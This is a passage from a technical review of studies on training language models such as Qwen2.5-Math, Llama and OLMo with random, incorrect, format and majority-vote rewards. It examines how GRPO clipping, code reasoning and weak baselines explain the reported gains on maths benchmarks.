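- **Incorrect:** the researchers label the problems by majority vote, keep only those where the majority is wrong, and give 1 to answers that match the wrong label.

Take the earlier problem of the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13. Suppose the model makes a sign error, takes the horizontal distance to be 2 instead of 6, and puts √85 in the box. Suppose also that √85 was its most common answer before training. The rewards for this answer and for a correct one would be:

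| Reward | Boxed √85 (wrong) | Boxed 3√13 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Format | 1 | 1 |
| Random | coin flip | coin flip |
| Incorrect | 1 | 0 |

If 3√13 had been the most common answer, the majority-vote reward would have gone to the right answer, and the incorrect-reward run would have left the problem out. The quality of the majority-vote reward therefore depends on how good the model already is. The incorrect reward always goes to a wrong answer. Researchers need the correct answers to construct it, so it saves no labelling work. They use it to test how much the content of the reward matters.

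### Results on Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The gains below were measured after 300 steps, and the 300-step accuracies are the starting score plus these gains. The accuracies after 150 steps come from a separate analysis in the same paper.

| Reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | +29.1 |
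| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | +13.8 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Incorrect | 73.6% | 73.5% | +24.1 |

The random reward achieved about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and the incorrect reward achieved more than four fifths. The format reward was well ahead of the random reward after 150 steps, but it then lost about eight points and looked like the weakest of the five after 300. We shouldn't read much into the order of the weaker rewards, because it depends on when training stops.

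Shao and colleagues also gave the reward at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points each time, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one of the 1,024 answers in a training step earns a reward. At zero, the model learned nothing, as expected from the mathematics of GRPO. The researchers attribute the gains to clipping, which they think amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in Python code.

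The effect was weaker on the smaller maths model. Most rewards improved both Qwen2.5-Math models within 50 steps, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards and gained only 4.9 points on AMC from them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper's text gives AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points from format, incorrect and random rewards. These figures are identical to the model's MATH-500 gains, so they are probably a copying mistake.

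The starting score raises a more serious question. In an online critique of several reinforcement-learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported before training with official or standardised measurements of the same models. *Spurious Rewards* was among the papers with discrepancies. They argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the original model with ordinary prompting, which requires no extra training.

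This makes a big difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's MATH-500 accuracy before training as 63.6%, a figure taken from another team. From that baseline, the random reward would have added about 7 points and the format reward nothing. This calculation mixes two test set-ups, so it can't replace the published gains, but it suggests that a good part of the 21.4 points came from correcting a poor start.

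Shao and colleagues became more cautious about what the gains mean. They hypothesised in the first version's abstract that training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining". They warn in the 2026 revision that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards and "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They now also recommend that researchers use spurious rewards as a control when testing a new method.

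### Results on eight other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama models and two OLMo 2 models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly under every reward except the random one. It gained an average of 30.6 points under the three rewards that changed how it wrote its solutions (ground truth, majority vote and incorrect). The 1.5-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. So incorrect rewards also worked on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random rewards produced clear gains mainly in the maths models.

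Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from informative rewards. The same was true on AIME, where it improved with ground-truth and majority-vote rewards but not with the others. OLMo2-7B gained only from ground-truth rewards. Gains outside the Qwen family were also substantially smaller, and some weak and spurious rewards reduced accuracy.

Majority voting may have failed on OLMo2-7B because the model solved only one problem in eleven. Its most common answer would often be wrong, so the majority-vote reward may have been close to a reward for incorrect answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right more often, so its majority answers could serve as more useful labels. This difference in accuracy might explain why the two models had different results, but it can't explain why Qwen improved when the labels were deliberately wrong.

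The models received different prompts, which weakens the comparison. The Qwen2.5-Math models received Alibaba's standard instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, while the other models received only the problem. A model that never boxes its answer can't earn the format reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This may have put Llama and OLMo at a disadvantage. The set-up may also have exaggerated the gains of the general-purpose Qwen models. Shao and colleagues measured 3.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B before training, whereas Chen, Gao and Wu measured 23.8% for the same model in their SFT study. At 3.0%, the model was presumably failing to state its answers in a readable form, so almost any reward that encouraged it to do so would have looked effective.

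Earlier training also matters. Shao and colleagues applied the rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and both models improved very little, even with ground truth. They suspect that the earlier training had brought these models close to what the method could achieve. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, a Llama model with previous reinforcement learning, behaved similarly. A method that fails on an instruction-tuned Llama may therefore also fail on an instruction-tuned Qwen. But earlier training doesn't fully explain the contrast between Qwen and Llama, because spurious rewards also failed on Llama models without instruction tuning.

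One result suggests that a reward without information about correctness can help a model outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse under both the format reward and the incorrect reward. Before training, it wrote Python in 98% of its answers, and 21% of these were right, compared with 40% of its plain-language answers. Shao and colleagues then changed both rewards to also require that an answer contain no Python. The model gained 8.9 points under the changed format reward and 5.5 under the changed incorrect reward.

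The added condition doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. It seems to have worked because it discouraged a habit that was bad for this particular model. Perhaps Llama would also improve under a reward that happened to discourage one of its own bad habits. In that case, the failures on Llama would show only that these five rewards don't suit it, not that it can't benefit from any spurious reward.

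### Training on a single problem

A reward can also be correct but cover very little material. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Yiping Wang, Qing Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem and its correct answer. It copied the problem to fill a training batch of, for example, 128 entries. The model still sampled new answers each time, so it could learn as long as some were right and some wrong.

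To choose the problem, they first trained a model on a larger set and recorded how its accuracy on each problem changed during training. They then ranked the problems by the variance of that accuracy. The problems they selected weren't especially hard, and the model could already solve them some of the time. They describe these as their results, in per cent:

| Problems used for training | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
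|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| About 1,200 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on one problem worked as well as training on a set of 1,200 that included it. Choosing that problem required training on the larger set first, so the total supervision was more than one answer. But careful selection seems to matter less than one might expect. In an online reply to a reader, one author estimated that fairly random problems do perhaps 5 to 10 points worse than the best one on MATH-500, and 2 to 3 points worse on average across the tests.

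In the conference version, Yiping Wang and colleagues report that only 7.0 points of the 18.1-point average gain don't come from answer format, so most of the gain evidently came from presenting answers differently. Seven points from one problem is still a notable result, though much less dramatic than the doubling of the MATH-500 score.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better still. This is evidence that the gain isn't confined to the topic of the training problem, but it doesn't settle whether the gain is confined to certain models.

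Yiping Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their abstract lists it among the models with "similar substantial improvements", alongside Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning solutions, but gives no separate figure for Llama. According to the author's reply, the problem they had selected using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also worked for Llama.

Shao and colleagues then trained all ten of their models on that same problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, close to the 29.1 it gained from ground-truth rewards on the full set of problems. Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.2. Models outside the Qwen family usually didn't improve, though Shao and colleagues mention a few exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could be one of these, in which case the two papers don't contradict each other.

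They found a similar pattern with test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions and uses its own majority answers as labels. Other groups have used a model's confidence in its answers as the reward.

In their replication of the original experiment, Shao and colleagues left out a term in the training objective that encourages varied answers, partly to keep training stable. Yiping Wang and colleagues had found that this term can improve one-example training. The differences in set-up may have a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in the replication, but the original team's released model scored 71.2% when Shao and colleagues tested it. If a change in set-up can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, it could also hide a modest gain on Llama.

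The choice of problem may have favoured Qwen too. Yiping Wang and colleagues had noted that different models may need different problems, but trying many problems on ten models would have taken a lot of compute. A better test would select a problem for each Llama model by the original procedure and use the original training objective. Until someone runs that test, the repetition is good evidence that the published recipe doesn't transfer reliably, but weaker evidence that no single problem would work for Llama.

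### Changing only thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues also compared Qwen and Llama, using correct rewards and an ordinary amount of data but allowing training to change only a tiny part of each model. If a model needs only a small change to do much better, it probably already had most of the necessary ability.

Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on a common technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is

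W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many layers can share. With 13 numbers stored at 16 bits each, the update takes 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems for three epochs. They report that training with a reward improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. They suggest that SFT makes a model learn every detail of the example solutions, while a reward indicates more directly what matters for the task.

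On GSM8K, Qwen used a given number of trained parameters more effectively than Llama at every scale tested. This fits the results with weak rewards. Llama can learn from correct rewards, but it seems to need a larger change to its weights.

However, GSM8K isn't a neutral test, because Alibaba used the benchmark's training problems for Qwen2.5-Math. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pre-training. A test on new problems would show whether Qwen is easier to improve in general or only on familiar material.

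The size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain too. A table in the same paper lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% before training, not 76%. From that starting point, reaching 91% would be a gain of about 3 points instead of 15. The table's MATH-500 results, from training on harder problems, give a better idea of the effect, though its figures for no training and for full fine-tuning come from another team:

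| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| 13 | 74.6% | – |
| 196 | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| 392 | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| all | 78.2% | 80.2% |

Training just 13 parameters was enough for most of the instruction-tuned model's gain. The maths model, which had improved so much with random rewards, gained nothing with 196 parameters and about 11 points with 392. So Qwen2.5 models also differ in how large an update they need, and the maths model needs a larger one than the instruction-tuned model.

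In one passage, Morris and colleagues attribute a score of 94.7% on GSM8K, with 13 trained parameters, to the newer Qwen3-8B, but the figure they refer to is labelled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the passage is right, Qwen3 also needs only a tiny update. Either way, the rewards were correct, so the result doesn't show how Qwen3 responds to random ones.

### Reports of random rewards working outside the Qwen family

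*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) most directly challenges the contrast between model families. The paper used the same kind of coin-flip reward, also tested mainly on MATH-500, and reports gains in the Llama and QwQ families "similar" to those of Qwen-Math. It concludes that the effect isn't tied to any single model or dataset.

QwQ is a poor example of a different family, because the Qwen Team made it. The evidence for gains outside Qwen therefore comes from Llama, and it matters which Llama model improved. Chen, Li and colleagues used both base models and distilled ones, which had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions. A distilled Llama may resemble a reasoning model more than it resembles the plain Llama-3.1-8B that Shao and colleagues trained. If random rewards help the distilled version but not the plain one, both teams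 could be right, and the gains would depend on what the model learned after Meta's pre-training.

This would fit the third explanation in *Checking the Checkers*, that random rewards help models that are already strong. It would also weaken the claim that leaked test problems are the only cause, since nobody has suggested that Llama memorised MATH-500 as much as Qwen may have. But the solutions used to train a distilled model could have included MATH problems, so a gain on MATH-500 alone wouldn't rule out leakage as the cause.

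By contrast, Oertell and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen, Li and colleagues, found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can make it worse. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell below its starting accuracy when trained with spurious rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems.

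Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping, the results of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards varied widely between runs. Some runs reached high accuracy, but the average run showed no meaningful gain. A single successful run on Llama would therefore be weak evidence that the method works there. Stronger evidence would require several runs on the same plain Llama model, with the same prompt and clipping rule.

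*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison of two OLMo 2 starting models, P1 and P2. It trains both models on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards. P2 changed more, and since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models themselves. In the larger comparison by Shao and colleagues, each model wrote its own answers, so researchers couldn't separate the effect of those answers from the effect of the model's earlier training.

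A second experiment replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens. One version put an instruction to solve a maths problem before the tokens, and the other used the tokens alone. P2 responded differently to the two versions. According to the paper, the instruction can prompt the model to produce useful mathematical behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to strengthen. If so, the updates could not have this effect on a model that can't produce such behaviour.

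OLMo2-7B's scores stayed flat under spurious rewards, but on this account a random reward might still improve a different OLMo 2 checkpoint (a saved stage of training). Researchers could then search OLMo's open training data for the text that causes the difference.

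## How can a random reward raise a test score?

A random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so it can't teach a model which methods work. But Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy from 49.4% to about 71%. They attribute this to a bias in GRPO that makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python, and its answers are right more often when they include it. The evidence that Python matters for this model is fairly strong, but it is much less clear that this bias makes the model write more of it.

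### The GRPO objective

After scoring a set of answers, GRPO updates the model several times using the same set. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model wrote 1,024 answers per step and went through them in eight batches of 128, with one update per batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. The objective allows for this difference:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ min( ρₜÂ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ) ].

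- **θ** stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts to make J larger.
- **E** is the average over problems and sampled answers.
- **t** is the position of a token in the answer, and the sum runs over all its tokens.
- **ρₜ** is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. A value of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely.
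- **Â** is the answer's score, or advantage: its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer has the same Â.
- **ε** is the clip range, which is 0.2 in these experiments.
- **clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)** is ρₜ, but never less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

Some versions, including the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also divide the sum by the answer's length and subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Shao and colleagues set this penalty to zero.

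Taking the smaller of the two terms limits how far an update can go in the direction the score favours, but it doesn't limit corrections to earlier updates. Suppose earlier updates have already made a token 30% more likely. If its answer has a positive score, the clipped term is smaller and constant, so the token adds nothing to the gradient. If the score is negative, the unclipped term is smaller, and the update lowers the token's probability at full strength.

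### Why random rewards should cancel out

A coin flip penalises right answers as often as it rewards them, so the fact that most of the model's answers are right doesn't explain why random rewards work. Suppose that 12 of 16 answers to a problem are right and the coin rewards 8 of the 16. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so rewarded answers score +1 and the others score −1. On average, six right answers and two wrong ones score +1, and the same numbers score −1, so the updates favour neither kind.

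This holds for any share of right answers. The scores in a group add up to zero because GRPO subtracts the mean, and the coin flip doesn't depend on the answer, so each answer's expected score is zero. Without clipping, the expected gradient is therefore

E[Â] · E[ Σₜ ∇ρₜ ] = 0,

where ∇ρₜ is the direction in parameter space that raises the token's probability fastest. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this.

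Although the average is zero, each update still moves the model in some direction, and a single run can drift a long way by chance, just as a gene variant can spread through a small population without being useful. Random drift alone could explain why some runs improve, but not why runs improve on average.

### How clipping upsets the balance

Clipping removes some of these pushes without removing the opposite ones. Let µ be the chance of a positive score multiplied by the average positive score. Since the scores average zero, the negative scores contribute −µ. In the example with eight rewards among 16 answers, µ is 0.5. The derivation by Shao and colleagues then comes down to three cases:

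| Token's ratio ρ | Gradient if Â is positive | Gradient if Â is negative | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | Â∇ρ | 0 | +µ∇ρ |
| Between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Â∇ρ | Â∇ρ | 0 |
| Above 1 + ε | 0 | Â∇ρ | −µ∇ρ |

The average update raises a token's probability if it has fallen by more than 20% and lowers it if it has risen by more than 20%. The derivation assumes that a token's ratio is unrelated to the score of the answer it appears in. This seems reasonable here, because training uses each answer for only one update.

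By itself, this would only pull the model back towards where it was at the start of the step. It becomes a bias because a probability can't exceed 1. With ε = 0.2, the limits are:

| Probability at the start of the step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A token with probability 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping never pushes it down, though it does push it up if it falls below 0.68. No token above about 0.83 can reach its upper limit. Clipping pushes a token at 0.5 up if it falls below 0.4 and down if it rises above 0.6. It pushes a token at 0.02 down after a rise of only 0.4 percentage points.

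Each step starts from the probabilities the previous step produced, and the clipping limits move with them. If a common token has risen from 0.85 to 0.90, clipping does not reverse the rise. Shao and colleagues argue that over many steps this concentrates probability on whatever the model already favoured.

The argument is about single tokens, so explaining a change in how the model solves problems takes a further step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B uses Python in 65% of its answers. If one token decided between Python and plain language with a probability of 0.65, clipping would resist both a fall below 0.52 and a rise above 0.78. The bias might instead act on the many predictable tokens within a Python solution, or a stronger habit on some problems might carry over to others. The derivation doesn't show whether either happens, so the explanation depends on experiments.

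### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways: deleting the clip from the objective, enlarging the batch, or sampling fewer answers per step. The last two each left only one update per set of answers. With a single update, every ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping can't apply.

With clipping, random rewards raised the score by about 21 points, and the model wrote more Python. The average probability of the sampled tokens also rose, as expected from the derivation. Without clipping, that probability stayed roughly constant, and none of the three alternatives reliably raised the score over about 650 steps.

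Some runs without the clip still reached high accuracy, depending on the random seed. The team suggests that groups of 16 answers make the updates noisy, and that the noise sometimes reinforces a useful habit by chance. Runs with only one update per set of answers were more stable, but they made one-eighth as many updates, so their flat scores may partly reflect less training.

These experiments suggest that clipping makes gains from random rewards more reliable. They don't show that clipping is necessary, since some runs improved without it.

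### Code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues use the term "code reasoning" for writing Python as part of a solution and predicting its output without running it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program that applies the distance formula. It had no Python interpreter, so it predicted the output, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 15 significant figures. It then gave 3√13 as its final answer.

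The team counted how often each model did this on MATH-500 before training, and how often the answers were right:

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B and the two instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote code. The table lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without Python as 35.0%, but the paper's introduction gives 28.0%. The lower figure fits the model's overall score of 49.4% better, so the table may understate the advantage of Python.

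The origin of this habit is uncertain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, but it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. The researchers suspect that it saw many solutions with code in pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argue that the training brings out memorised answers rather than this habit.

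Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python rose to around 90% within the first 15 steps under every reward except the random one, where it rose more gradually and eventually reached 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards, it later fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. *Spurious Rewards* interprets this fall as a sign that correct rewards also teach the model something new.

To see how much of the gain came from switching to Python, Shao and colleagues sorted the test problems by how the model answered them before and after training. For each group, they divided the net increase in solved problems by the increase across the whole test. These are averages over the rewards that changed how the model wrote its answers:

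| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in percentage points | 23.5 | 28.5 | 30.6 |
| Share from plain language to Python | 58.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Share from Python to plain language | 8.6% | 2.0% | 93.9% |
| Share from Python both times | 11.6% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Share from plain language both times | 21.4% | 16.5% | 5.9% |

After 150 steps of training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had switched from plain language to Python on 142 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on those problems had risen from 23.9% to 69.0%. This gain accounts for about 64 of the 78 additional problems it solved. On problems where it used Python both before and after training, its accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%. Random rewards evidently made the model more inclined to use code reasoning without making it better at it.

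This still doesn't prove that Python caused the improvement. The model may use Python mainly on problems suited to code, and something else in the training could have raised both accuracy and the use of code. Researchers have to directly change how often the model uses Python to separate these possibilities.

### Forcing and forbidding Python

The simplest intervention requires no training. Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." and measured MATH-500 accuracy again:

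| Model | Change in points | Forced opening | Usual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

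One sentence brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 64.4%, close to the 65.0% it reached after 150 steps of random rewards. This is good evidence that the model could already solve many more problems than it did at the start. The same sentence made both Llama models much worse, so even a training method that made Llama write Python probably wouldn't help it.

The team also trained models by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". After 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, while other models improved little.

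Shao and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the no-Python condition that had helped OLMo2-7B-SFT. The format reward no longer improved the model, which suggests that its effect depended on code. The incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, but it helped less on AMC and AIME. Ground-truth rewards still worked. Python therefore can't be the only habit that training strengthens. The team didn't report the random reward with this condition, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the random-reward gain would remain without Python.

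Avoiding repetition seems to be another useful habit. The Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo do, but often not in answers that contain code. Giving a reward of 1 to any answer in which no string appeared more than ten times improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models improved little or got worse. Some of the apparent benefit of Python may come from avoiding repetition.

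Putting placeholder Latin text before each problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 to 68.8% without any training. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect, but the model's usual score is so far below what it can reach that a random change to its input or weights has a decent chance of helping.

### Qwen2.5-7B improves by giving up code

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, writes Python in 92.2% of its answers, although its plain-language answers are correct much more often. Ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect rewards all made it use less Python, and 93.9% of its average gain came from problems on which it switched to plain language. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the model often improved more than under the original rewards.

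No single behaviour explains the results across the Qwen family. The maths models gain by writing more Python, while Qwen2.5-7B gains by writing less. Qwen2.5-1.5B never writes Python unprompted, yet it improved when forced to. Shao and colleagues don't know why the two general-purpose models respond differently to the forced opening despite having the same pre-training data.

The random reward is the exception among the Qwen2.5-7B results. It didn't reduce the model's use of Python, and it brought no clear gain. This fits the idea that random rewards strengthen whatever a model already does most. If a model writes Python nine times out of ten and does badly with it, strengthening that habit won't help. On this account, Llama doesn't benefit because its usual way of writing solutions includes no better-performing habit for random rewards to strengthen. This is plausible, but partly inferred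 from the failure itself, since nobody has listed all of Llama's habits and checked which ones go with right answers.

A reward for wrong answers can steer Qwen2.5-7B away from a bad habit because it isn't random. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the solutions that reach them are largely correct. In the distance example, a solution that ends in √85 applies the right formula but makes one sign error. An answer also has to be complete and readable before the checker can match it to any label, so the incorrect reward partly works like a format reward. Neither mechanism applies when a coin flip decides the reward, so the random case needs a separate explanation.

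### Is the clipping effect large enough?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues argue that clipping is too weak to be the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and the same learning rate and clip range, and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also derived a bound on its effect by splitting the objective into a raw term, which would remain without clipping, and the correction that clipping adds. For a group of 16 answers with 4,096 tokens each, the raw term is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction.

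This comparison isn't decisive, because the raw term has no consistent direction when rewards are random. Over n independent answers, its contributions mostly cancel and their sum grows roughly with √n, while any consistent push from clipping grows with n. If the consistent part were a seventeenth as large as the random part in a single answer, the two would be equal after about 17² = 289 answers, and a training run uses about 307,000. But 17 is only a lower bound, and the true ratio may be far higher. The bound also relies on a simplified update that treats each token's probability separately, whereas tokens in a real network share parameters.

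Experiments by Chen, Li and colleagues are a more serious challenge to the clipping explanation. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 often rose after training without clipping and could fall after training with it. Shao and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. The teams may have used different software and prompts, and results without clipping vary so much between seeds that a few runs can show either a gain or a loss. Still, if clipping were the main cause of the gains, accuracy shouldn't rise so often without it.

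One of Shao and colleagues' results also fits poorly with their clipping explanation. When each answer had only a 0.001 chance of a reward, about one in 64 problems per step produced any non-zero scores. Clipping only affects answers with non-zero scores, and only after earlier updates in the same step have changed the model. It would have had few chances to affect training, yet accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points. Clipping could still be the cause, since common optimisers scale up small gradients, but the size of the gain is harder to explain.

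Chen, Li and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model more certain. They measured its entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible answers and low when it concentrates on a few. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which matches the token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured. The two groups disagree about whether the extra certainty improves accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues found that accuracy could rise whether entropy rose or fell, so they conclude that lower entropy doesn't cause the gains.

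Their mathematics also explains why entropy can rise without clipping. For a choice between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, they find that one small random update changes entropy on average by about

−c η² [ 1 + (1 − 2β) ln( β / (1 − β) ) ],

where η is the step size and c is a positive number that depends on the group size. Entropy falls if β is between about 0.18 and 0.82 and rises if the choice is more lopsided. If we treat Python against plain language as a single choice with β = 0.65, random updates would tend to make the model more one-sided even without clipping. But the formula gives the same result for β = 0.35, so it doesn't favour Python. This would fit the wide variation between unclipped runs, where some models may happen to settle on the better habit.

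Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with RLOO and REBEL, two methods without such shortcuts, which they say follow an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Random rewards left the model's performance unchanged, while ground-truth rewards changed it. They attribute the unexpected effects in other studies to heuristics in GRPO such as clipping and normalisation. Normalisation alone can't push the model in any direction on average, because the normalised random scores still average zero, so their result gives some support to the clipping explanation. However, it is hard to reconcile with Chen, Li and colleagues' report of gains without clipping.

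Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their 2025 abstract, but their February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation. Their ICML 2026 summary again attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO towards behaviours that the model already strongly prefers. The revised abstract and the summary don't address the objection that the effect is too small. The derivation shows the direction of clipping's effect, but neither side has convincingly measured how much of the gain it causes.

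### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen, Li and colleagues propose that what matters is how often the model is already right. If most sampled answers are correct, few wrong answers can earn a reward by accident, so random rewards should do less harm. They define the damage as the difference between the total score that correct answers would get from an accurate reward and the total they get from coin flips. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, then

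expected damage = n(G − n)/G, and variance of the damage = n(G − n)/(4G).

With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are correct, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75. This can help explain why stronger models have steadier training curves. But the expected damage is also 3 when only 4 answers are correct, so the formula alone doesn't give strong models an advantage over weak ones. The paper also reports that when more than half the answers are correct, a smaller share of the damage comes from cases where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones.

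A bigger difficulty is that the account doesn't explain why accuracy should rise. An accurate reward would give the correct answers a total score of n(G − n)/G, which equals the expected damage. Random rewards therefore remove the whole useful signal on average, however strong the model is. Less damage can explain why a model doesn't get worse, but an improvement needs another cause. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that when a strong model already concentrates on correct solutions, concentrating further may be enough to raise accuracy. This resembles Shao and colleagues' proposal, and it can't explain the gains in runs where entropy rose.

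The experiments suggest that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. A Llama-3.1-8B model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning solutions improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, although its training collapsed at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't achieve similar gains. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained on past AIME problems instead of the easier standard set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress in 20 passes through the data, while the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B improved early on. So the same Qwen model may respond to random rewards on one set of problems and not on another.

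But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Of the two OLMo 2 checkpoints in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, P1 comes from the end of pre-training and P2 from early in mid-training. On synthetic arithmetic problems, P1 started at 2.5% and P2 at 13.5%. These are the results of training both on the same stored answers and random rewards, with 16 runs per combination:

| Model that wrote the answers | Model trained | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
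|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P1 | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| P1 | P2 | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| P2 | P1 | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| P2 | P2 | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The most striking result is that P2 reached 80.0% after learning from P1's answers. P1 solved so few problems that nearly all of those answers were presumably wrong, so we would expect little benefit if the gain depended on the number of correct answers. P1 itself barely improved on the same material.

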